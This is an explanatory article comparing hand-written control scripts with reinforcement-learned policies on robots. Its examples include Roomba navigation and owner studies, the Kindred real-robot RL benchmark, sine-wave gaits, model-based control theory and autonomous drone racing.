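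iRobot defended random driving for years, even after a competitor, Neato, had brought out a robot that cleaned in straight lines. In IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CTO Paolo Pirjanian Talks Present and Future of Robotics*, the interviewer recalls a company representative's argument that several random passes clean better than straight lines, and Pirjanian points to a Consumer Reports test in which the Roomba came first. The random robot does pass over each spot three times on average in 20 minutes. But a robot that knows its position could make three passes in the same time and miss nothing, so this is an argument for repeated passes and not for randomness. The test compared whole machines, including their brushes, and cannot separate the two either.

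### Readable rules and an unpredictable path

Anyone who reads the script above can say what the robot will do in any situation it covers, but not where it will be in ten minutes. A one-degree difference in heading moves the robot 7 centimetres sideways over four metres, which is enough to make it hit or miss a chair leg, and after that the two possible paths have little in common. The random turns are meant to make its path even harder to predict. The line follower's small network was the opposite, because nobody could read it but its behaviour on a familiar track was predictable.

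An engineer can still predict averages, such as the coverage after 20 minutes, and check individual rules, such as the one that keeps the robot off the stairs. But faults look different from those in a factory cell. A dirty patch under the table after one run isn't evidence of a fault, because about 5% of the floor is dirty after any 20-minute run. If the same patch stays dirty for seven daily runs, the chance of that happening by luck is less than one in a billion, so something must be keeping the robot out.

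How readable a robot's rules are also depends on who has access to them. When *Mechanical Engineering* asked whether there was more to the Roomba than a few rules, it was told that the company did not give out all the details of its algorithms. Owners had to work out the rules by watching the robot, and many saw a personality instead. For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 owners, 18 of whom felt that their robot had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics. One man described one of his two Roombas as crazy and the other as refined, although he knew that they ran the same or similar software. The difference probably came from their sensors, their wear or the rooms they cleaned, which would fit Brooks's remark about complex surroundings.

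Owners did learn to diagnose some faults without the script. They knew that a robot circling on one spot, the "Circle Dance", had dust on its sensors. The rules were fine, but the robot needed cleaning, which took about a quarter of an hour. Most owners cleaned it nearly every time they used it.

### People adapt their homes

The most striking result of the field studies is how much people changed their homes for the robot. Forlizzi and DiSalvo's 2006 study, the first of them, noted that the physical surroundings mattered a great deal and that people removed obstacles. In Sung and colleagues' 2007 interviews, 27 of the 30 households had made changes. They raised cables off the floor, moved furniture and lifted chairs so that the robot could pass underneath. One owner threw away a shaggy rug, and another replaced the refrigerator with one that had enough space beneath it. Some people rearranged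 their homes before the robot arrived. But the researchers had recruited these owners from an online forum for enthusiasts, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary buyers.

Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, avoided part of this problem by giving Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance. They visited the homes 149 times in total, following each household for six months. At first everyone expected to run the robot in the whole home. After the robots broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture, people began folding rugs and picking up clutter before each run. They also made permanent changes, such as cutting the tassels off a rug or putting a book under a lamp that the robot kept trying to climb. After six months, many households ran it in one room at a time. Under the idealised formula, this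 makes no difference to coverage, since an hour in 60 square metres gives the same coverage as 20 minutes in each of three equal rooms. In a real home, though, the robot may take most of that hour to find its way through a doorway, and a person who carries it to the next room makes up for its lack of a map.

One man had said beforehand that he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear up for it, and he stopped using it after a few runs for that reason. Another household was satisfied with the cleaning but gave up after five months because of breakdowns.

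Enthusiasm was weaker still in Switzerland. In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) followed nine households for six months in 2011. Three made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally and two rejected it. One woman left her Persian carpets in place and ran the robot only in the kitchen. Participants had expected it to pass over each spot once and finish sooner than they would themselves, and many did not wait. A third of the 141 runs with a recorded length lasted 15 minutes or less, because people tended to switch the robot off by hand. A robot that runs longer to make up for having no model of the home works badly for people who won't wait. Nine households that volunteered for a free robot are too few to estimate how common this is, but they make it hard to believe that nearly everybody rearranges the furniture. *Domestic Robots and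 the Dream of Automation*, a later Danish study by Schneiders, Kanstrup and Skov with 24 participants, also included the physical environment and people's responses to breakdowns among its main themes.

All these changes are feedback through the surroundings, the slowest of the three loops. The robot cleaned better after a month although nobody had changed its program. This kind of improvement does not carry over to another house. One owner in the 2007 study took his Roomba to his parents' home and ended up guarding it, because so many things on the floor could jam it. The manufacturer may also credit the program for results that come partly from tidier floors.

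### Cables, pet waste and learned recognition

Extra cleaning time can make up for simple rules only where a mistake does little harm. A loose cable may be too light to press the bumper, so the collision rule never applies and the brush winds the cable in. Pet waste is worse, because any contact makes a mess, and a robot that wanders over 95% of the floor then spreads it over much of the room. In both cases the robot has to recognise the object before touching it. Writing a rule for what a cable looks like on every kind of floor and in every light is very hard, but an algorithm can fit one to labelled pictures. Interconnects' *Can robots be autonomous and unintelligent?* reports that iRobot had to build its own library of pictures of household objects, taken from floor level.

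According to *Roombas* (2025), a student's short history of the product, the Roomba 980 introduced camera-based mapping in 2015, the i7+ brought a more advanced version in 2018, and the j7+ added the ability to avoid cords and pet waste in 2021. The history treats mapping and obstacle avoidance as the current stage of development.

To build a map, the robot tracks fixed features from one camera image to the next and calculates its position from them. Engineers can write that calculation by hand, and the robot no longer needs to bounce at random once it has a map. Recognising a cable, by contrast, depends on learned parameters, but the robot's response can still be a readable rule, such as keeping 10 centimetres away.

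So a programmer can still correct the distance by editing a number. But if the robot mistakes a dark sock for pet waste and leaves the floor around it dirty, the company has to retrain and retest the network, just as it would the line follower's network. In the meantime the owner can pick up the sock, as owners of the first Roombas did.

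## Scripts and reinforcement learning compared on the same robots

Published results in which a script beat learning on a real robot are rare, but one large study reported several. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) tested four RL algorithms on three robots, mainly to find out how well the algorithms worked outside a simulator. The researchers also ran a script on each task for comparison with the learned policies. They worked at the robotics company Kindred and used over 950 hours of robot time for more than 450 runs.

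### Three robots, six tasks

The first robot was a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The second was a single Dynamixel motor, a type used in robot arms and humanoids. The third was the Create 2, the hobby version of the Roomba.

| Task | Goal | Script | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, two joints | Bring the fingertip to a random point in a plane | Timed joint move | 3 hours |
| Arm, six joints | The same, in three dimensions | Timed joint move | 4 hours |
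| Motor, reaching | Turn to a random angle | PID controller | 45 minutes |
| Motor, tracking | Follow a moving angle | PID controller | 2¼ hours |
| Create 2, driving | Drive forward as fast as possible in a small walled arena | Two rules | 2 hours |
| Create 2, docking | Reach the charging station within 30 seconds | Built-in routine | 3¾ hours, plus resets |

The arm's script is one command, the same kind of timed joint move as in the factory program, with the target's joint angles and a duration of two seconds. For the motor, the researchers tuned the constants of the PID controller separately for each task. The driving script fits in four lines, with wheel speeds in millimetres a second:

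```
if front_left > 0.55 or front_right > 0.55:
    wheels(-150, +150)     # wall ahead: spin on the spot
else:
    wheels(+150, +150)     # straight ahead
```

For docking, they used a routine that comes with the robot. It moves the robot back and forth until the charging station's infrared beams reveal the line running straight out from the wall, then aligns the robot with that line and drives it slowly forward.

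The four algorithms train neural networks by trial and error. TRPO and PPO raise the probability of actions that led to more reward, and limit how much each update can change the policy. DDPG and Soft Q-learning estimate how much reward each action will bring. DDPG shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates and adds random noise to try others. Soft Q-learning keeps its choices random but picks actions with higher estimates more often.

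TRPO, PPO and Soft Q-learning improved with training on every task where the researchers ran them. DDPG did poorly on the arm and the motor, so the researchers left it out of the Create 2 tasks. Overall, the scripts outperformed the learned policies, in some tasks by a large margin. According to Mahmood and colleagues, this happened where a scripted solution was well established or easy to write. In docking, where they thought a script was not obvious or easy to write, RL "appeared more competitive". With TRPO, the robot learned to dock quite often, but its movements were not smooth.

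This fits the advice to hard-code when the dynamics are nearly deterministic. The researchers repeated some TRPO runs four times with the same random numbers, which in a simulator would give four identical runs. The repeated runs stayed similar on the arm and the motor, but diverged in the driving task because small differences left the robot in different parts of the arena.

The number of moving parts is a poor guide to how hard a behaviour is to script, so the results give less support to the idea that scripts suit simple robots. Moving six joints instead of two made the arm's task much harder to learn, but the script only needed a command with six angles instead of two. The Create 2 has just two wheels to control, yet docking was the hardest of the six behaviours to script, because it required interpreting the infrared beams and approaching at the right angle.

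### Was it a fair comparison?

The motor's script, a PID controller, had an unfair advantage because the researchers did not limit its current. The learned policies could send the motor at most 100 milliamps when reaching and 50 when tracking. More current means more torque, so the script could start and stop the motor faster than any learned policy could. Some of its lead may come from this rather than from how it was written, and the published scores do not separate the two.

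On the arm, the unequal conditions favoured the script for some targets and the learned policies for others. The script took two seconds to reach any target. A learned policy could turn a joint at no more than 0.3 radians a second, or about 34 degrees in two seconds, so the script was faster when a target needed a larger turn than that. But a learned policy could reach a nearby target in less than two seconds.

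The scoring favoured learning, because the score was the reward, which the algorithms were designed to maximise and the scripts were not. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which built on Kindred's published code, advises researchers to make clear what makes an algorithm good before they decide how to measure it. In docking, the score can easily be a poor measure of usefulness, because the robot earns reward for every second it spends on the station. Suppose a script always docks after 15 seconds of a 30-second attempt, while a learned policy docks after 5 seconds but only in 60% of attempts. Both then average 15 seconds on the station and score about the same, but an owner who wants a charged robot in the morning would choose the script.

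Docking also has the least evidence. The researchers made only two runs, both with TRPO, whereas in the other tasks they made four or five with each algorithm. Even if TRPO learned to dock in only half of all runs, both runs would succeed a quarter of the time. The script also helped to train the learned policy. After a failed attempt, the reset program called the built-in docking routine and then backed the robot straight out for 3.25 seconds. If the routine had succeeded, the next attempt began with the station directly ahead, and the robot only had to drive forward. After a successful attempt, the program backed the robot out along a random curve to make the next attempt harder.

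### Hand design in the docking reward

RL did not free the researchers from designing the docking behaviour, because they had to design its score. In each cycle the robot received

R = τ(150X + 10Y + 5Z + 4V)

Here τ is the length of the cycle, 0.045 seconds. X is 1 while the robot is charging, Y is −1 for each pressed bumper, Z measures forward movement, and V measures how squarely the robot faces the station. The robot therefore gains 150 points for each second on the station and loses 10 for each second with one bumper pressed.

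Mahmood and colleagues chose the four weights by hand so that the penalty and the two bonuses were similar in size and docking was worth far more. They also chose nine smaller weights, between 0.05 and 1, to calculate V from the infrared readings. In total they chose 13 numbers, compared with two in the driving script (a threshold and a speed).

Without the extra terms, the robot would get no reward until it docked by accident, which is unlikely because it hardly ever makes proper contact when it approaches at an angle. The bonuses lead it towards the station, but if the docking weight were 5 instead of 150, a robot that kept driving around in front of the station might earn as much as one that docked. The arm's reward was −d + exp(−100d²), where d is the distance to the target in metres. The researchers included the second term to make the arm precise. It adds only 0.02 at a distance of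 20 centimetres but 0.99 at one centimetre.

Designing the reward took much the same knowledge as writing a script. Somebody had to know that the robot must approach squarely and slow down at the end, which the built-in routine spells out as instructions. The two methods differ when an engineer has to correct a fault. If the robot hits the wall beside the station too often, she can reduce the approach speed in a script and predict the effect. With RL, she might raise the bumping weight from 10 to 20, train the robot for about four more hours, and then check whether it docks more gently or now avoids the station altogether.

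### Settings, hot motors and tangled cables

Each algorithm also has settings that a person chooses before training, such as the number of layers in the network and the size of each update. Mahmood and colleagues drew 30 random combinations of seven settings for each algorithm and tried them all on the two-joint arm and on the motor. These are the arm's scores, averaged over the whole of each run:

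| Algorithm | Best of 30 | Median | Worst of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 187 | 83 | −88 |
| PPO | 177 | 65 | −134 |
| TRPO | 159 | 60 | −125 |
| DDPG | −5 | −96 | −124 |

The first three algorithms perform fairly similarly with good settings, but any of them may learn nothing with bad ones. TRPO's best settings for the arm ranked 17th out of 30 on the motor, and its best settings for the motor ranked 22nd on the arm. The other algorithms were more consistent, and the researchers concluded that settings from one task are a reasonable starting point for another but need retuning for the best results. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues had already reported in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) that learning on the same kind of arm could also depend heavily on how the task was set up, so omitting details made results hard to reproduce.

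Going by the length of the runs, the search for settings took about 450 hours, almost half of the robot time in the study. A PID controller needs tuning too, but it has only three constants, and an engineer knows what each one does. The study did not record how long people spent on the scripts or on the rewards, so it can't show which approach needed less human work in total.

Trial and error also strained the hardware. With many of its settings, Soft Q-learning produced such aggressive movements that the motors overheated and overnight experiments failed. The Create 2 could not run unattended while cabled to a computer, because somebody had to untangle the cable from time to time. Only the UR5 ran for days without anyone intervening.

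### Faster learning since 2018

Learning on real robots has become much faster since 2018, when the Create 2 had a two-hour run to learn to drive forward and turn away from walls. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which a four-legged robot learned to walk forward in 20 minutes without a simulator. That is a sixth of the time, and a four-legged robot is harder to control. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the Kindred researchers fixed the length of their runs in advance, so their robots may have learned the essentials sooner. Someone would have to repeat the six tasks with current algorithms to get a reliable figure.

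Learning also needs less computing power than it did in 2018, when updates were so slow that the researchers had to give the robots fairly long cycles. Most such algorithms store past experience and learn from it in large batches, which is too much for a small on-board computer. In *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) found that these methods fail badly when they can store only a little experience. Their own method learns from each new piece of experience as it arrives and then discards it. They used this method to train a real robot arm and a mobile robot.

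Robots are still slow to learn other tasks this way. *WorldSample* (2026) describes physical trial and error as the main obstacle to using RL for handling objects, since learning from scratch still takes a massive number of attempts. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) adds that many of the faster methods rely on frequent human corrections or large pre-trained models, and that researchers have tested them mostly on tabletop tasks.

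Scripts are therefore still useful even where RL is the eventual goal. *MuJoCo scripted manipulation with human-readable robot actions*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch, advises that work on a complex robot rarely starts with a policy trained entirely by RL. Engineers often begin with scripted motions, feedback controllers and recorded demonstrations, and later use rewards to refine behaviour that already works. In its example, a simulated UR5e arm puts a cube in a bowl without any learning, using commands such as "close the gripper".

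### Walking with a few sine waves

A walking robot has no fixed base and usually has more joints than the Create 2 has wheels, so the usual advice would favour learning. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a simple formula could get instead. Each joint follows its own wave:

q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here q is the joint's target angle at time t, b is the middle of its swing, and a is the size of the swing. The phase shift φ determines when the joint moves relative to the others. The clock θ runs at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints use the same two speeds.

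The formula contains no sensor readings, so a computer can calculate every target angle before the robot moves. A PD controller (a PID controller without the integral term) still provides some feedback, because it measures the joints and turns the target angles into torques. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the robot's surroundings, not the policy, since most robots come with one.

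A person wrote the formula, and an algorithm found the numbers by trying 30 combinations at a time and drawing the next 30 from around the best ones. The policy is therefore technically learned, but it is as easy to read as a script. For the simulated swimmer, a chain with two joints, the whole policy consists of a frequency of 0.62 cycles a second and a phase shift of 0.95 of a cycle between the joints. The purpose of each number is also clear. Without the phase shift, for example, both joints bend at the same time, and the swimmer's score falls from 356 to −82.

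The researchers tested these oscillators on five standard simulated robots against several algorithms, including PPO and SAC, a relative of Soft Q-learning. They trained each algorithm for a million steps and repeated each experiment ten times. The scores mainly reflect how fast the robot moves forward.

| Simulated robot | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
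| Ant (four legs) | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

SAC scored between two and four and a half times as much as the oscillators on every robot except the swimmer. It stayed ahead on those four even when the researchers gave the oscillators three times as many steps. The results were mixed against PPO. (PPO's figures for the hopper and the walker are identical, including the margin of error, so one is probably a copying mistake.) However, PPO needed on average 800 times as many parameters as the oscillators, and SAC 27,000 times as many. Training for the half-cheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor with the oscillators and 80 minutes with SAC.

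Raffin and colleagues then tested the trained policies with noise added to a single sensor, or with its reading fixed at zero or at a large constant value. SAC's performance dropped quickly, PPO's fell less, and the oscillators were unaffected. A version of SAC trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it and did well, so the sensor wasn't necessary. This may explain why two dead wall sensors on one of Kindred's Create 2 robots did no visible harm. They were already dead during training, so the policy could not come to depend on them. Mahmood and colleagues gave another possible reason, which is that four working sensors remained, arranged symmetrically. Either way, anyone testing a learned policy should include tests in which sensors fail after training.

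The oscillators also did better on a real robot, a cat-sized machine with four legs, eight joints, and springs between the motors and the legs. The researchers trained both policies in a simulator that modelled the springs but not the motors, then measured how fast the real robot walked over ten attempts.

| | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

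SAC lost 95% of its speed when its policy was moved from the simulator to the real robot. The policy sent rapidly changing commands that worked in simulation but made the robot jerk, and that can damage the motors. The oscillators have fewer than 25 numbers to tune and produce smooth movements by design. With them, the robot walked at 0.36 metres a second, the fastest anyone had recorded for it.

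The researchers deliberately left out measures that engineers normally take, such as randomly varying the simulator's physics and penalising jerky movement, so the test doesn't show that RL fails on real legs. But those measures also take human work. Engineers put the knowledge that walking is smooth and rhythmic into the oscillators' formula, and they would have had to put it into the reward or the simulator for SAC.

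### Rough ground

The oscillators' obvious weakness is that their policy receives no information about a push, and if the robot falls over, its legs keep swinging. When the researchers pushed the simulated robots about 50 times in each run, the oscillators' performance dropped too.

Rough ground disturbs a robot at almost every step. Each foot of a four-legged robot can be in the air, standing firmly or slipping, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and different forces act on the body in each. A steady walk on a flat floor goes through a few of these combinations in a fixed order. On a rocky path, a foot may touch down early on a stone 3 centimetres high. The formula still lowers the leg as planned, and the PD controller pushes harder because the leg has not reached its target angle. If the feet are 40 centimetres apart, the stone alone tilts the body by about 4 degrees, and the next foot then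 lands at the wrong moment too.

An engineer can write rules for this, such as "stop lowering a leg when it meets resistance" or "step wider when the body tilts". But the rules affect each other, like the Roomba's rules for walls and stairs, so she has to make them work together in every combination that occurs. An arm bolted to the floor avoids these problems even with six joints, because its base stays still and it touches nothing on the way to the target. So "simple" in the usual advice should refer more to how many different contacts a robot has to handle than to how many joints it has.

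People can write feedback rules by hand to keep a robot balanced in changing conditions, and Atlas apparently ran over rough ground without any learned control, so Raffin and colleagues go too far in considering RL essential for this. But such rules take specialists a long time to write, whereas a simulator can produce the experience RL needs automatically and let the robot fall as often as necessary. Raffin and colleagues also acknowledge that RL has handled much harder walking than their tasks on flat ground, and cite Miki and colleagues (2022) on four-legged robots in the wild.

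Figure AI claims in *Introducing Helix 02* that a neural network called System 0 replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code in its humanoid robot. The network controls balance and coordinates the whole body. The company trained it on over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and with RL in simulation. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that the network has 10 million parameters, runs 1,000 times a second, and trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. Even if each simulation ran no faster than real time, together they would produce as much experience in 17 seconds as Kindred's robots did in 950 hours.

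The Decoder reports the line count only as Figure's claim. The count may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that the network balances the robot better than the old code did. To show that, Figure would have to publish how often the robot fell with each. In the demonstration, the robot worked at a dishwasher, closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder pointed out that the dishes were plastic and that there was no data on error rates or on the number of attempts behind the video. A kitchen floor is also flat, so the video doesn't show how well the robot balances on rough ground.

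If the claim is right, Figure's engineers lost less readability by replacing their code with a network than the owner of a line follower would by replacing her script. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 38 working days to read 109,504 lines, and could hardly keep them all in mind. But hand-written code is divided into parts. An engineer who saw the robot stumble while turning could look for the routine that controls turning and test it separately. A network with 10 million fitted parameters has no such routine, so she would have to retrain and retest the whole network.

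## Drone racing: learned policies against controllers built from known physics

A racing drone has four propellers and must fly through a series of square gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. It touches nothing on the way, so it avoids the changing contacts that make legged robots hard to script. Its motion follows from Newton's laws and some measured constants, and 13 numbers describe its position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. The first drones to beat champion pilots used learned policies, even though the usual advice would favour a controller designed from the physics. This raises the question of whether known dynamics are enough.

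### Computing a policy from a model

The simplest case is the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). It assumes that the dynamics are linear:

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

Here x lists the robot's deviations from where it should be, u lists the commands to its motors, and x′ lists the deviations one step later. The matrices A and B contain the physics. An engineer also chooses two matrices, Q and R, which set how much deviations and commands cost at each step:

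cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The policy with the lowest average cost is u = −Kx, where

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

and P is the solution of a standard equation (the Riccati equation) in A, B, Q and R. A computer finds K almost at once, and the robot doesn't have to try anything.

In practice the engineer only has estimates of A and B. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if she treats the estimates as exact and they are off by at most e, the extra cost is at most a constant times e², provided e is small enough.

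Suppose a drone's sideways deviation x grows by 20% per step if nothing corrects it, so that x′ = 1.2x + u + noise, where u is the command. To keep the arithmetic short, this example puts no penalty on commands, although the theorem requires one. The best policy is u = −1.2x, which cancels the deviation in one step. If the engineer estimates 1.3 instead of 1.2, her policy is u = −1.3x, which overcorrects and leaves a tenth of the deviation on the other side. In general, the fraction that remains equals the error e in the estimate, and the average squared deviation is 1/(1 − e²) times the best possible value.

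| Error e in the model | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 178% |
| 1 or more | No limit, because the deviation never settles |

When the model's error is small, the performance loss is very small, though doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. With a good model, RL could at best find the same K after many trials, so there is no reason to learn the policy. The model is also easy to improve. Its error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error to about a tenth and the performance loss to about a hundredth.

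The last rows of the table show why the theorem holds only for small errors. Mania and colleagues compared their result with an earlier, more cautious controller whose shortfall from optimal performance grows in proportion to e. That controller does worse when the model is good but stays stable with larger errors. Both results assume the motors can carry out any command, however large, which is not true of a drone at full throttle.

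### Planning the fastest path and following it

Racing therefore needs a controller that accounts for the motors' limits. The standard design has two stages. First, a planner computes the time-optimal trajectory, which specifies the drone's position, tilt and motor thrusts at each instant. This takes hours, so engineers do it before the flight.

In the second stage, *model predictive control* (MPC) keeps the drone on the timetable. At each step the controller uses the model to predict the next N steps, and searches for the commands that minimise

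J = Σ ( ‖x_k − x_ref,k‖² + ‖u_k − u_ref,k‖² )

where x_ref and u_ref are the planned states and commands, and the engineer weights the terms with matrices like Q and R. The search only considers commands that the motors can deliver. The controller sends the first command, measures where the drone is, and solves the whole problem again.

A variant called contouring control needs only a smooth path through space, with no timetable for following it (*Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight*, 2021). The controller chooses the speed itself, balancing progress along the path against staying close to it.

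Both controllers are hard-coded, since a person wrote the model, the cost function and the limits. A person could work out the line follower's next command in their head from its script, but not the next command from either of these controllers. An engineer can still read what each controller minimises and look at the path it predicts.

### Lap times at the physical limit

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared these two controllers with a neural network trained by RL. All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. The designed controllers used it for prediction, and the RL policy trained in a simulator built on it, so RL still depended on knowledge of the physics.

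The researchers tested each controller from 50 random starting positions in simulation, with a 40-millisecond delay. They ran one test with the simple model, randomly varying its thrust and drag, and one with more realistic aerodynamics. Then they flew a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

| | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
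| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking gave the fastest laps when its model was nearly right, but it crashed the real drone immediately after launch. A time-optimal plan always uses all the available thrust. If the battery weakens and the motors deliver 5% less thrust than planned, the drone falls behind schedule and has no spare thrust to catch up. The 40-millisecond delay is also a problem, because a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 60 centimetres in that time.

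The same designs can fly reliably if engineers leave a margin. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers capped the planned thrust below what the drone could deliver. The drone then completed every run, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The RL policy's laps took 13% less time, but about one run in seven failed. Giving up that much reliability for speed may make sense in a race, but it would be a poor choice for a drone that inspects bridges.

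### Better optimisation or a better objective?

Song and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for RL's advantage. One was that RL is better at optimising, so they trained a policy on the tracking objective that MPC uses. MPC followed the timetable more closely than this policy, and both performed poorly with realistic aerodynamics.

To test the other explanation, they kept the RL algorithm and changed the objective. One policy learned to follow the timetable. The other received this reward at every step:

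r = (previous distance to the next gate) − (current distance) − 0.01 × (speed of rotation)

It also lost 10 points for a collision and gained 10 for finishing. The researchers didn't randomly vary the physics in either case. With realistic aerodynamics, the policy trained on gate progress still passed every gate, while the one trained on the timetable failed. They concluded that RL's main advantage is that "it optimizes a better objective".

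When the drone is late, the tracking objective still penalises every departure from the timetable, even if the drone can no longer keep to it, so the drone may cut a corner and hit a gate. The progress reward has no timetable, so the policy can learn the best way to the gate from wherever the drone is. In the tests, the policy also learned to fly closer to the middle of the gates.

Progress towards the gates is still a substitute for lap time, though. A drone that gets 10 metres closer to a gate earns 10 points however long it takes, apart from the small penalty for rotation. Faster flight scores higher because the algorithm gives later rewards less weight. Someone had to find a formula that rewarded speed, just as the Kindred researchers had to for docking.

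The main comparison was also somewhat unequal, because the RL policy trained with randomly varied thrust and drag and a simulated delay, while the designed controllers used a single fixed model. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a study of a drone with an arm attached, found that earlier comparisons often favoured RL by giving it better access to the objective, data or information about the path ahead, any of which could make the results misleading. Song and colleagues' second test avoids much of this problem, because both of its policies used RL and neither trained with random variation.

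### The reply from optimal control

If the objective made the difference, a designed controller with a better objective should catch up. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the earlier study, tested this with contouring control. It added a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate to the space between the gate's inner corners. The controller had to keep the predicted path inside this tunnel, so it could not trade clearance from the frame for speed. The team also corrected the model with flight data and used an algorithm to tune the controller's settings for lap time. The drone reached over 80 kilometres an hour, with lap times similar to those of the best RL policy, and never hit a gate in simulation or in real flight.

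Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, put the gate-progress objective into a model-based controller. The usual solvers cannot handle this objective, because the target jumps whenever the drone passes a gate. Their controller makes many random variations of its last plan, simulates each one, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. It sends the drone the first command of the averaged plan, then repeats the process. They had to add a penalty near each gate, because otherwise the drone could steer toward the next gate and away from the current one. The controller matched or beat versions that followed a planned path. It needs only the positions of the gates, whereas, according to Zhao and colleagues, RL policies overfit to the track they trained on. *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*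 (2026) also counts retraining for each new track as a drawback of RL.

A survey, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers comparisons on many kinds of system. MPC did better in most comparisons where the model was known, by less than 4% in two cases and by 16% in a third. RL did better where models were poor, but those studies did not try control methods designed to tolerate model errors. By contrast, *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting at the limit, ahead of the best MPC. That claim is too strong for drones, given the lap times Krinner and colleagues reported.

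So drone racing narrows the condition of known dynamics but does not refute it. A good model is enough when its errors are small compared with the thrust or torque the robot has in reserve to correct them. A factory arm usually has plenty in reserve, but a drone at full throttle has none. The drone's designer also has to decide what it should do when it can no longer follow the plan, and that decision depends on what the drone is for, which can't be derived from the equations of motion.

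### Swift against three champions

Song and colleagues' policy also beat three champion pilots in time trials in Zurich in June 2022, after ten minutes of training in simulation. The drone's position came from 36 cameras around the hall, which located it to within millimetres 400 times a second. IEEE Spectrum's *Superhuman Speed* remarked that such drones were, in a sense, cheating.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described a fairer contest in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Their system, Swift, used only a camera, motion sensors and a computer on board. One part of it estimated the drone's position, partly by detecting the corners of the gates. A small neural network trained with reinforcement learning turned that estimate and the position of the next gate into commands. The network was rewarded for progress towards the gate, with a bonus for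 keeping it in view.

Swift raced the same three pilots, who had practised on the track for a week.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, but an evenly matched racer would win that many by luck about one time in five. Swift also recorded the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time, which is stronger evidence of its speed. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, though its camera took only 30 pictures a second and the pilots' cameras took 120.

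Swift lost ten races, four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. The policy had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, but the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if their drone still worked. Swift's gate detector relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail.

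Swift was robust because the researchers had corrected its simulator with measurements from real flights, not because of learning alone. In simulated tests, the time-optimal plan with MPC produced the fastest lap under ideal conditions, but it could not complete a lap with realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates. Neither could two other RL policies, one of which had trained with randomly varied physics. This conflicts with the result of Song and colleagues, whose policy handled realistic aerodynamics without data from real flights. The two studies came from the same laboratory, so the outcome probably depends on details of the training.

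### Abu Dhabi, 2025

The races in Zurich took place on the researchers' own premises. In April 2025, the organisers of an independent competition in Abu Dhabi set the track, supplied single-camera drones and allowed no external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, describes the winning system. Its network sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, and the drone flew two laps of 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reaching about 100 kilometres an hour.

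The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent recorded a time. In the final against Yuki, who had won the other semi-final in 20.74 seconds, neither drone recorded a time. The system's times were impressive, but three races are too few to establish how often it would beat a champion.

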